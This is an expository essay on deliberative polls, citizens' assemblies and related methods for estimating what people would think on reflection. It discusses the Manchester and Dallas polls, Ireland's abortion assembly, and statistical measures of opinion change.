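# Deliberative polls and informed-opinion experiments as estimates of what people would think on reflection

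## What an informed verdict is and which methods claim to measure it

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey the same random sample of people twice, before and after the participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question competing experts. The American political theorist James Fishkin proposed the format around 1990, and by 2000 researchers had run such polls in countries including Britain, Australia and Denmark. It is one of a group of methods for estimating what people would think about a public question if they knew more and had time to weigh it. A government could use such an estimate as advice. It might also serve as a standard for judging opinions that people took from a campaign, a newspaper or a chatbot.

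The second use addresses an old difficulty, which is telling whether someone was persuaded or misled on a question with no agreed answer. Suppose a man comes to oppose a congestion charge in his city after an evening with a persuasive neighbour. If the neighbour told him that drivers would pay £40 a day and the real figure is £4, anyone can look up the figure and see that the neighbour misled him. But there is no agreed answer to whether the city ought to have the charge, so an observer can see only that the man changed his mind after a conversation. One proposal is to compare his new belief with his *informed counterfactual verdict*, meaning the belief he would hold if he were adequately informed and had a fair chance to think the question through. If he would still oppose the charge after hearing the best case for it, the neighbour gave him a view he can stand behind. Otherwise, his opposition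 depended on his not having heard or considered something.

When we compare a person's belief with what he would think on reflection, we are judging the belief, not the conduct of the neighbour who influenced it. A liar can persuade him of the view that reflection would have supported, and an honest friend with one good argument can lead him away from it.

### From ideal observers to ordinary people

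Philosophers have long studied the notion behind an informed verdict, *idealized judgment*, which is the judgment someone would make under specified ideal conditions of information and reasoning. Their accounts differ mostly in how ideal the conditions must be. Roderick Firth's is the most demanding. His 1952 analysis holds that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, where an ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact and can bring all of them vividly to mind. Firth accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that people have no clear access to such a being's reactions and no clear reason to feel bound by them. He returns to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a standpoint that people develop through the everyday experience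 of judging others and being judged by them. The objection about access is the more serious one for measuring an informed verdict, because no survey can include an omniscient respondent.

John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) describes a competent moral judge who need not be more than normally intelligent. The judge knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and can imagine what the conflicting interests mean to the people who have them. A *considered judgment* is one that such a judge, with nothing to gain or fear from the outcome, makes after carefully investigating the facts and after everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side. Rawls later condensed these conditions to having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach the right decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's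 *Reflective Equilibrium* explains.

Rawls also refused to define competent judges by their conclusions, because that would be circular. A standard for telling when someone has been misled must avoid the same circularity. Otherwise, an analyst could count people as informed only when they agreed with him and conclude that everyone else had been misled. The conditions for an informed judgment therefore have to be set first, without restricting what people may conclude. Later empirical work differs from Rawls on whether judges must agree. He required considered judgments to be stable across competent judges, so if a third of them decided one way, a third the other way and a third could not say, none of their judgments would count. A deliberative poll would report that split as its result.

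Richard Brandt and Peter Railton applied the idea to what is good *for an individual*. Brandt, as Loeb (1995) summarizes him, treated as rational only those desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagined giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with faultless reasoning about means and ends, and called the resulting person A+. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. A+ considers what he would want for A in A's circumstances, rather than what he now wants for himself, because their needs can differ. For instance, A may badly need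 information that A+ already has.

Two of Railton's footnotes matter more here than the main text. In one, he grants that giving a person all this knowledge "may perturb his psychology" and so alter what one wished to observe. Even asking people about their preferences, or getting them to reflect, he adds, tends to shift the preferences they express. In the other, he asks whether there is a definite fact about what A+ would want. His tentative answer is that people can often say how a desire would change after one small correction of belief, and that a long series of such corrections might lead all the way to A+ if their order makes no difference, which he calls a big "if". The question of order becomes practical when someone has to decide which briefing chapter comes first. There are also objections of principle. Zhuang (2025), for example, argues that the full-information account is either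 circular or without normative force.

Fishkin and his colleague Robert Luskin proposed to stop imagining the idealized person and go and look. Thought experiments need controversial stipulations about how people would reason, they argue; Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, put the observed behaviour of participants in place of those stipulations. They define deliberation as weighing competing considerations through discussion that meets five conditions:

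- **Informed:** speakers support their arguments with reasonably accurate factual claims.
- **Balanced:** arguments meet contrary arguments.
- **Conscientious:** participants are willing to talk and to listen, with civility.
- **Substantive:** they consider arguments on the merits, whoever makes them.
- **Comprehensive:** every view that a significant part of the population holds gets attention.

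All five are conditions on procedure, as Rawls's mostly were. They are also matters of degree, which makes the project feasible, since an experimenter can move people some distance towards the ideal without anyone having to reach it. The stated aim is correspondingly modest and falls well short of complete knowledge, thought or discussion. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, describe the final survey as a picture of what the public would think if it knew and thought much more about the issues and had discussed them much more, with a much wider variety of fellow citizens.

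### The quantity to estimate

A little notation, borrowed from the statistics of cause and effect, makes it easier to see what such a picture is a picture of. For a person *i* and a fixed question, let

- Y_i(0) be the opinion that *i* holds as things stand, and
- Y_i(1) be the opinion that *i* would hold after adequate information and deliberation.

The opinion can be a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or simply 1 for support and 0 for anything else. Y_i(1) is then the person's informed counterfactual verdict. The verdict of a population of N people is the average

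V = [Y_1(1) + Y_2(1) + … + Y_N(1)] / N,

and the difference between V and the average of the Y_i(0) is the amount by which adequate deliberation would move the public as a whole.

Y(0) and Y(1) are both less well defined than the notation suggests. Any pollster can collect Y(0), but Bradburn (1998), in *Polls*, points out that it may reflect little prior thought. Respondents take about 15 seconds to answer a question in a typical telephone survey. Those who already have an opinion recall it, while the rest form one on the spot from whatever the wording, the sponsor's name or the previous question has brought to mind, so their Y(0) is partly a product of the questionnaire. Bradburn therefore expected deliberation to change answers mostly on new or obscure topics, and to have little effect on views about abortion, say, or on a National Rifle Association member's views on gun control. Some political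 scientists go further and hold that people can get close to their informed preferences by using simple cues, such as which party backs a proposal. In that case, Y(0) and Y(1) would nearly coincide, and measuring Y(1) would be a waste of time. Whether they coincide has to be tested, and the answer can differ from one issue to the next.

Y(1) has a worse problem because, for almost everyone, it never occurs. A pollster can record Y(0) for someone who stayed at home, but Y(1) is the opinion that person would have held after deliberating. Sending him to deliberate next month would help a little, but the news may have changed by then, and a whole electorate cannot take the same weekend off. For participants, researchers can record opinions before and after deliberation, but not the opinions they would have held on the closing day had they never come. Researchers estimate those opinions with a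 *control group* of comparable people who answer the same surveys but do not deliberate.

Random selection justifies generalising from the participants to the wider population. If 300 people chosen by lot deliberate and 180 of them then favour the congestion charge, the estimate of V is 60%, with a margin of error of between five and six percentage points by the usual formula. This assumes that the people who accepted the invitation respond to deliberation much as those who declined would have. Fishkin and Luskin report that participants in their polls have tended to be somewhat older, better educated and more interested in the topic than people who declined. These slight differences are reassuring about who attends, but they can't show how the people who declined would have responded, because nobody has observed them deliberating.

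Knowing that V is 60% does not tell us what the man himself would think. If 50 of 100 people support the charge before deliberation and 60 support it afterwards, perhaps ten opponents changed their minds and nobody else did, or perhaps 30 opponents and 20 supporters switched sides. Every initial supporter keeps his view in the first case, but two in five abandon it in the second. Researchers who follow individuals through a poll can tell these cases apart, and so can say how often people who started with the man's view ended up in favour. That is still a rate for a group, and adding his age, income or education would sharpen it very little if Fishkin and Luskin's experience is typical. They found that such characteristics explained almost none of the variation in who changed and in which direction. A population verdict can show whether a belief is common or rare among people who have deliberated,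 but we would need evidence about this particular man to say that he would give his belief up.

### Four ways of estimating it

The definition of Y(1) doesn't specify what counts as "adequate," and each of the four methods uses a different standard. Each method therefore produces and measures a different version of the informed state, depending on what the researchers change and what they leave alone.

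The organizers of a **deliberative poll** keep the people and the questions the same and change nearly everything else about how those people encounter the issue: the facts they see, the arguments they hear, the people they discuss it with and the attention they pay. They seek no vote or consensus, so each participant's final answer stays private, and the average of those answers estimates V directly. Participants who know they will attend a visible, often televised event start following the news and talking with their families weeks ahead. Most of these conversations are with people who already agree with them. Fishkin and Luskin therefore describe three questionnaires, one at recruitment, one on arrival and one at the end. Comparing the first with the last gives the effect of the whole experience, and comparing the second with the last gives the additional effect of the weekend. Neither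 comparison shows which part of the experience changed people's answers.

A **citizens' assembly** also starts from random selection, and writers often group it with the deliberative poll as a *mini-public*, a small and roughly representative body convened to deliberate. Assembly members meet several times, learn about the issue, and then vote on recommendations. They have more time than poll participants, but they also have to produce something together. The organizers' broad question stays fixed, but members can draft and amend the proposals, so there may be no earlier answer to the same question to compare with the final vote. The result is a collective decision, reached partly by negotiating over wording, and it need not match the average of what members would each have said in private. If an assembly of 100 splits evenly, the margin of error is about ten points either way when the result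 is read as an estimate for the country.

Researchers who run an **information experiment** change much less. They give randomly chosen people some facts or arguments, give the others nothing or something irrelevant, and compare the opinions of the two groups. Because chance alone decides who reads what, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including the week's news, so the experimenters can attribute a difference in opinion to the text much more confidently than they could in a deliberative poll. But Y(1) is then only the opinion of someone who has read a page, without meeting other participants, questioning what it says or hearing how it strikes people in other circumstances. Leaving these out may matter a good deal. Bradburn reports from talks with participants in deliberative polls that they felt their exchanges with one another were the most important part of the event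 and the time with experts the least important, though what people feel changed their minds is weak evidence about what did.

With **statistical imputation** nobody's information changes at all. Analysts take an ordinary survey that includes some questions of political fact, and fit a model that relates opinion to knowledge and to characteristics such as age, income, education and party:

opinion = f(knowledge, characteristics).

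They then keep each respondent's other characteristics fixed, set knowledge to the level of the best-informed respondents, and use the model to predict the respondent's opinion. The average of these predictions is the *imputed informed opinion* of the population. A farmer who knows little about politics thus gets the opinion the model predicts for a well-informed farmer of the same age, income and party. The method is cheap and works on existing surveys, but it depends on the assumption that the first farmer, if he learned more, would come to think like the second. People who follow politics closely may differ from those who do not in temperament or in values that no survey recorded, and the model would then wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to knowledge. Deliberative polls lend the assumption some support, since Fishkin and Luskin found that the participants who knew most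 at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change in opinion. But those participants may also have listened hardest, so the finding does not separate the effect of the facts they learned from the effect of everything else they took part in.

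## How a deliberative poll or citizens' assembly is run

Of the four methods, only deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies bring people together to talk. Organizers of deliberative polls have kept to much the same sequence since the first one, in April 1994, when 301 people from across Britain spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe that weekend in detail in *Considered Opinions*. America in One Room followed the same sequence on a larger scale. It brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, and 523 of them completed the closing survey. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report the results proposal by proposal in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, so this poll is a good case to work through.

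### From the agenda to the closing questionnaire

The organizers first settle the questions. For Dallas, they took five subjects largely from an earlier survey of the issues Americans wanted the presidential campaign to address: immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They then chose 47 specific proposals on those subjects that candidates or other policymakers were already discussing. Fixed wording lets researchers ask the same questions before and after deliberation. But participants cannot amend the proposals, so a compromise that isn't on the list cannot win.

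Covering more subjects leaves less time for each. The Dallas timetable alternated 90-minute small-group and plenary sessions, so with one session of each kind per subject, a group had about ten minutes for each proposal. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), which reproduces the organizers' account, reports that participants could concentrate on the proposal they found most relevant. Some ratings may therefore have changed with little or no discussion of the proposal. By contrast, participants in Manchester had five and a half hours in small groups for crime alone, and the 49 policy questions they answered overlapped heavily.

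The designers then draw a sample. For Manchester, they used the electoral register to draw 40 parliamentary constituencies, then a polling district within each, then individual electors, 74% of whom gave an interview. For Dallas, the survey organization NORC drew registered voters from AmeriSpeak, its standing panel of randomly selected households. A panel is quicker to use, but it adds an earlier round of selection, because its members have already shown that they don't mind answering surveys.

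How many people to invite depends on what the organizers want to report. With 523 participants, the usual margin of error for a percentage is a little over four points. But the paper's counts include only about 120 Republicans and 178 Democrats, so the margins for a party's level of support at any one time are about nine and seven points. A change is easier to measure than a level, since the same people answer twice. Members of a discussion group also influence one another, so their closing answers provide less information than the same number of separate interviews. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With 13 people to a group and ρ taken as 0.05 for illustration, 523 participants provide about as much information as 327 separate interviews.

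Paying participants widens the range of people who come, because an unpaid weekend of politics appeals mainly to people who already like politics and have the time. The Manchester organizers offered £50, a free weekend at a good hotel, a tour of a television studio and the chance to question political leaders. They also repeatedly telephoned people who were undecided about coming.

Participants answer the first survey before they see any of the briefing materials. In Manchester, the interviewer mentioned the event only after the respondent had finished the questionnaire, so nobody had a reason to read up beforehand. In Dallas, the briefing gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, in print and in short videos, after experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked it. The organizers also kept the words Democrat, Republican, Trump and Obama out of the materials.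 Stanford University's *Could deliberative democracy depolarize America?* quotes one of them, Larry Diamond, explaining that they wanted people to discuss the issues without stereotyping themselves or each other. The choice is defensible, but it limits the estimate to what voters think when nobody tells them which party is behind a proposal, which is rare outside the event.

The organizers then assign people at random to small groups. In Dallas the groups averaged 13 people and stayed together all weekend, each with a moderator trained not to hint at a view. Smaller groups give each person more time to speak but need more moderators. Each group discusses the arguments and agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer in front of all the groups. Choosing questions gives the group a shared task that doesn't require its members to agree on the answers. Groups in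 Dallas could also send factual questions to neutral fact checkers.

At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again, confidentially. Fishkin and colleagues think this protects participants from the social pressure that group decisions can create in citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries.

All of this can also happen online. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe the platform they built at Stanford, which replaces the human moderator with software. Organizers save on travel, hotels and venues, carers and people with health problems can take part from home, and a narrow question can have its own two-hour session. But people who have committed less are more likely not to turn up, some lack a quiet room or the necessary skills, and participants don't share meals. The developers cite a Finnish trial that randomly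 assigned participants to meet in person, use ordinary video chat with a moderator, or use the platform, and found similar shifts of opinion in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. These results support online polls as a cheaper substitute, though only for people willing to accept any of the formats. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that the 2021 edition, on climate and energy, met entirely online with more than 900 participants.

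The other decision about format is whether to meet for one weekend or several. Over a single weekend, hardly anyone drops out, and outside events have little time to change opinions. Meeting over several weekends gives participants time to absorb difficult evidence and ask for more. But it also takes up much more of their free time, and anyone who joins late as a replacement has missed part of the evidence.

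### What changed in Dallas

Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on the 26 of the 47 proposals on which the parties were extremely divided at the start. A proposal met this standard if at least 15% of each party were at opposite ends of the scale and most members who took a side agreed with their own party's extreme. By the end of the weekend, the party averages had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as significant. The 19 include the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement on which the gap between the parties did not shrink significantly but Republicans moved from opposition to support, joining the Democrats.

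The largest shifts over the weekend were about 40 percentage points. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. The average ratings below show that "moving closer" can mean several things.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
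|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants must return home before applying | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Government bond for each newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Federal minimum wage of $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

On the first four proposals, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one of them moved further. On the Green New Deal, a programme of investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap widened slightly. For an estimate of V, the informed verdict of the whole population, where participants end up overall matters more than the distance between the parties. Participedia reports that the average rating of the newborn bond among all participants fell from 5.1, near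 the middle of the scale, to 2.5, which is strong opposition.

Some of this movement could have come from the news, or from answering the same questions twice. To rule that out, NORC surveyed a control group of 844 registered voters at about the same times. Researchers subtract the controls' change from the participants' change:

effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where P and C are the averages for participants and controls, and 1 and 2 mark the first and second surveys. Take Democrats' feelings towards Republicans, on a thermometer scale where higher means warmer. Among participants, the average rose from 19.49 to 32.56, and among controls it slipped from 21.75 to 21.06. The effect is therefore 13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76 points. The same sum for Republicans' feelings towards Democrats gives 14.89. On the policy proposals the controls hardly moved, and when Fishkin and colleagues made the same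 comparison there, the parties had converged significantly on 20 of the 26.

The control group helps in judging the paper's claim that, among people who began at 0 or 10, the two sides converged on all 26 proposals. A person at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards, so some convergence would appear even if respondents had ticked boxes carelessly. Controls who began at 0 or 10 were under the same constraint, but participants converged significantly more than these controls on every proposal. The constraint therefore cannot explain all of the participants' convergence.

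According to Participedia, NORC drew one representative sample and divided it at random into a treatment pool and a control pool. In the treatment pool, 2,741 people answered the first survey, and the organizers assembled the 526 who went to Dallas from those willing to go. In the control pool, 1,101 people answered the first survey and 844 answered the second. Random assignment therefore determined who could be invited, but not who attended. The published comparison is between about a fifth of the treatment pool, who were willing to spend a weekend on politics, and about three-quarters of the control pool, who were willing to answer a second survey. It measures the effect of the weekend only if the participants would have changed as the controls did had they stayed at home.

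The researchers could have kept the benefit of the random division by surveying the whole treatment pool again, including those who stayed at home. Suppose the pool's average warmth towards the other party had risen by 2.6 points more than the control pool's. If the invitation alone changed nobody, the whole difference came from the 19% who attended, and the effect on them was 2.6 / 0.19, or about 14 points. Researchers can also hold a lottery among volunteers who have already agreed to take part, although the organizer of a national event would then have to tell many of them to stay at home. Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) used a design close to this. They randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two US senators to discuss immigration online, think it over alone, or only receive information. Comparing these groups separates the effect of discussion from the effect of reading,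 which isn't possible when the only control group receives nothing.

The accounts also differ on what the Dallas control group received. According to Participedia, both groups got the briefing materials, but Fishkin and colleagues write that the control group did not. If the published paper is right, which seems more likely, the effects above are those of the whole experience, including the briefing materials.

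### Who comes and who stays away

Survey researchers raised the problem of selection early. Their main target was the National Issues Convention, a televised deliberative poll that Fishkin and NORC held in Austin, Texas, in January 1996, on the economy, the family and America's role in the world. Everett Carll Ladd, who directed the Roper Center's archive of opinion polls, called the method flawed science and dubious democracy. Warren Mitofsky, a pioneer of the exit poll, was as scathing. Roughly half of the people interviewed beforehand had not come to Austin, so critics doubted that the participants still represented the public. They also argued that a weekend among television cameras and politicians is so unlike ordinary life that the participants stop being a sample of the public.

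The organizers answered the second complaint by saying that deliberation is meant to change the participants. A deliberative poll starts with a representative sample so that, by the end, participants differ from the public only in having deliberated. This answer works only if the sample is representative to begin with, which the first complaint disputes.

The organizers' best evidence on how participants differ from people who stay away comes from Manchester, where Luskin and colleagues had interviewed 869 people and could compare the 301 who came with the rest. The two groups differed significantly on 14 of 102 questions, when chance alone would produce about five. Most of the differences were small. The clearest was in knowledge, with participants 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the right answer on five of eight factual questions. Luskin and colleagues reply that ordinary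 polls have the same bias, usually to an unknown degree, and that starting with better-informed people tends to understate the effect of deliberation because they have less left to learn. They concede that Manchester had no randomly assigned control group.

That is a good defence of the starting sample, but it doesn't show how the people who declined would have responded to deliberation. Luskin and colleagues recognize that the most worrying bias would be in people's readiness to change their minds, and then declare all such worries groundless. Yet someone who declines because he dislikes having his opinions challenged may answer all 102 questions just as a participant would.

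A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of the population that would attend if invited. The change that deliberation would produce in everyone is then

Δ = aΔ_A + (1 − a)Δ_S,

where Δ_A is the change among those who attend and Δ_S the change that would have occurred among those who stay away. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home fell by 39 points. If 19% of Republicans are the attending kind and the others would have moved just as far, the national figure is also 39 points. If the others would have moved half as far, it is about 23. Only if they would not have moved at all does it fall to 7. The direction of a large shift is therefore fairly safe, but its size is much less certain.

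Weighting can partly correct for differences between participants and the population. Suppose that 40% of a population has a degree but 60% of participants do, and that after deliberation 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates support a proposal. The raw result is 62% support. Weighting each group by its share of the population lowers that to 58%. The correction works when the graduates who took part resemble those who didn't, and the same is true of non-graduates. It can use only characteristics that the survey recorded, so it doesn't correct for unrecorded traits such as curiosity, stubbornness or a dislike of being among strangers. It also reduces precision somewhat, because the result depends more heavily on the answers of a few people from underrepresented groups.

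Dropping out after the event starts is a smaller problem for a weekend poll. Only three people in Dallas failed to finish, although almost a quarter of the controls who took the first survey did not take the second. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) checked whether later losses had made the groups less alike. They found that the average differences between participants and controls in demographics and party stayed stable for more than a year, even though the participants' opinions had largely drifted back after ten months. At the outset, the two groups also gave nearly identical answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. This is mildly reassuring, because that question is the closest thing in the data to a measure of open-mindedness.

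### Ireland's assembly on the Eighth Amendment

Like deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies use random selection, briefings and small groups, but they end with a vote. Fishkin and colleagues mention one in British Columbia with about 160 members who met over successive weekends. The best-known example is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which the Irish parliament set up in 2016 with 99 members and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. Parliament made the Eighth Amendment the assembly's first subject. Voters had approved this amendment in 1983, putting the equal right to life of the unborn and the mother into the constitution and so prohibiting almost all abortion. A polling company recruited the members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region. They received expenses but no fee.

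The Irish members spent five weekends on the question between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard lawyers, doctors and ethicists, then campaigners from both sides, and listened to recordings of women describing their own experiences. Between presentations, they talked at small tables with facilitators and put questions to the speakers. Anyone in the country could send in a submission, and more than 12,000 arrived. The members discussed and amended a draft ballot paper, and on the final weekend they voted by secret ballot in stages. In a deliberative poll, participants would instead have answered their initial questionnaire again.

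On the first ballot, 79 of 91 members, or 87%, voted against keeping the constitutional provision in full. On the second, 50 preferred to replace or amend it and 39 to delete it. On the third, 51 wanted the replacement to authorize parliament to legislate on abortion, and 38 wanted the constitution itself to deal with it. On the last ballot, members voted on possible grounds for abortion one by one, and 64% recommended making it lawful without restriction as to reason, though they differed on how late in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then considered the recommendations, and the government drafted a referendum. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted to replace the Eighth Amendment with a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law. Turnout was 64%.

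These votes measure something different from a private survey. A survey respondent rates every proposal separately, and her answers have no consequences. In the Irish assembly, later ballots depended on earlier ones, so by the third ballot a member who wanted the provision simply deleted could only choose between two replacements. The votes also had consequences, so a member who favoured deletion might have voted for a replacement because she expected it to be legally safer or easier to pass. Her forecast would then be counted as her opinion. Secrecy protected members from pressure while voting about as well as a confidential questionnaire would, so Fishkin's contrast between the two formats is weaker here than for assemblies that seek consensus. Sampling error is a more serious limitation. The 56% majority for replacement over deletion was within the ten-point margin of error for a body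 of this size, so another assembly drawn by the same method might well have voted the other way.

In the assembly, 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reason, and in the referendum 66.4% voted to remove the constitutional bar. These figures measure support for different things, though admirers of the assembly often point out how close they are. Voters did have some idea of what would follow the referendum, because the government had already announced that it would allow abortion on request up to twelve weeks. But the assembly's first ballot was closer to the referendum's wording, and its 87% was about 20 points higher than the referendum result.

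The referendum confirms that the assembly had not taken a position the electorate would reject. Opponents could reasonably have suspected that the 99 members were a liberal sample or that the experts had steered them, and a defeat in May 2018 would have strengthened that suspicion. The Yes vote is much weaker evidence that the assembly had found what the Irish would think on reflection. Voters had been through a hard-fought campaign, but most had not heard five weekends of evidence. The assembly and the electorate would also have agreed if members had arrived with the same views as the public and deliberation had changed no one's mind. A private survey before the first weekend, using the wording of the final ballots, could have shown whether members' views changed, but they were still settling that wording on the last weekend.

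## Measuring how far opinions move and whether they stay moved

Participants in a deliberative poll answer each question twice, so researchers can measure how far opinions moved, which they could not do from the Irish assembly's votes. The several ways of measuring this can give conflicting results. The average answer can stay the same while half the participants change theirs, and opinions can converge without any discussion.

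### Five measures of change

*Net change* is the second average minus the first. It is the right measure for estimating V, which is itself an average, but it misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Participants in the 1994 Manchester poll on crime were asked whether death is the most appropriate penalty for some crimes. Their average went from 3.80 to 3.79 on a five-point scale, yet 42% gave a different answer the second time. The average on ending the presumption of innocence went from 2.66 to 2.64, and 55% changed their answers.

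*Gross change* counts individual movements of opinion, which Luskin and colleagues measure in three ways. On a typical question in Manchester, just over half of the participants changed their answer at all. Slightly over 40% changed sides, counting moves into or out of the neutral middle, and 10 to 15% crossed from one side to the other.

Gross change also counts careless answers as movement. Someone who ticks one of five boxes at random each time will change their answer four times out of five. Luskin and colleagues show how flimsy ordinary opinions are by citing the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same question two years apart. The pattern looked as if a small group never changed and a much larger one answered at random. But if opinions are that flimsy, many of the Manchester participants would have changed their answers even if they had spent the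 weekend at home, and without a control group nobody can say how many.

*Variance* measures how spread out the answers are. It is the average squared distance from the mean. When it falls, people have moved closer together, but it doesn't show who moved.

*Movement toward the middle* is the tendency of people who start high to come down and people who start low to go up. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure it as the correlation between a person's first answer and the change that follows, with the sign reversed. Chance alone produces a good deal of it. Suppose that everyone answers at random both times, so that the first answer X and the second answer Y are unrelated and have the same variance σ². The covariance of X with the change Y − X is then −σ², and the standard deviation of the change is √2σ, so

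corr(X, Y − X) = −σ² / (σ × √2σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

With the sign reversed, the measure is 0.71 in a poll where nobody had an opinion to soften.

None of these measures shows whether the people who used to agree with one another still do. Goyal and colleagues therefore add *Kendall's rank correlation*, or τ. It takes every possible pair of participants and checks whether the one who was more favourable in the first survey is still the more favourable in the second:

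τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs.

τ is 1 if every pair of people keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs reverse as keep it. Many people give identical ratings, so the researchers add a tiny random number to each person's answers, the same one in both surveys. Two people who tie in both surveys then count as having kept their order.

The table below shows why the order matters. Two groups of five people rate a congestion charge from 0 to 10, and both groups start with the same ratings.

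| First rating in both groups | Second rating, group A | Second rating, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 6 |

In both groups, the average stays at 5 and the variance falls from 10 to 2.5, so the groups would look identical in a report of averages and spread. Everyone in group A moved halfway to the middle, and all ten pairs kept their order, so τ is 1. In group B, six pairs kept their order and four reversed it, so τ is 0.2. The person who started at 7 now leans against the charge, and the person who started neutral is now its strongest supporter. Movement toward the middle is high in both groups, at 1 in group A and 0.87 in group B.

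Goyal and colleagues treat a pattern like group A's as a possible sign of conformity, and one like group B's as a sign that people have reconsidered. That is a reasonable first guess, but random answers would also lower τ. τ can also stay high despite a great deal of persuasion. If every member of a hostile audience becomes five points more favorable, τ is still 1.

### People who only answered the questions

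Goyal and colleagues applied these measures to two online polls held on Stanford's platform in collaboration with Meta. In the 2022 Meta Community Forum, on harassment and safety in virtual worlds, 6,342 participants in 32 countries answered 71 questions. In the 2023 forum, on generative AI policy, 1,529 participants in four countries answered 44 questions. Participants joined up to four small-group sessions. Control groups of 6,101 and 1,094 people for the two forums answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussions. The table gives the median across questions, except in the last row, which gives the share of questions on which opinions became more spread out.

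| Measure | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Movement toward the middle | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |
| Questions with higher variance | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

In 2022, participants moved closer together on a typical question, but the controls converged more, so deliberation seems, if anything, to have worked against convergence that would have happened anyway. Surveying only the participants would have made it look as if deliberation had brought them together. In 2023, deliberation added to the convergence. In both years, controls moved toward the middle nearly as much as participants did, so very little of that movement is evidence that discussion softened anyone's views.

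Goyal and colleagues attribute the controls' convergence to *panel conditioning*, a change in answers caused by having been asked the same questions before. Someone who has never thought about moderators in virtual worlds may choose an extreme rating at first, then think about the question between surveys and choose a milder one. A control group can't separate this from other influences, because its members also see the news and answer inconsistently. To isolate panel conditioning, researchers need people who answer only at the end. The National Issues Convention of 1996 had such a sample, as well as a group of non-participants who answered twice. Luskin and colleagues report that most of the significant changes among participants held up when compared with either group. An ordinary control group is usually enough for judging the effect of deliberation, because subtracting its change removes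 all these influences together.

Discussion also pushed people apart on some questions. In 2022, variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions among participants. Among controls it rose on only two, by less than 1% each. The changes in variance were also about three times as widely scattered among participants as among controls. Deliberation therefore did not consistently reduce or increase disagreement across these questions. The results were more uniform for the 2023 questions on generative AI, where variance fell by more than 10% on 45% of questions among participants, against 14% among controls. Participants came closer together on AI policy, but these figures don't indicate which policies they came to favour.

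Goyal and colleagues put the most stress on the change in rank order. Participants had a lower τ than controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023, which the researchers interpret as genuine reconsideration. The difference is consistent but small, since deliberation added only two or three reversed pairs in every hundred. In 2022, about 35 of every 100 pairs of controls reversed their order (τ = 0.296), compared with about 38 of every 100 pairs of participants (τ = 0.248). In 2023, the figures were about 31 and 34. Most of the reshuffling therefore also occurred among controls, who had merely answered twice, although some of it comes from ties broken at random.

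The consistency across questions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people answered all of them. If participants answered slightly more erratically than controls for any reason, such as tiredness after four sessions, τ would fall on almost every question.

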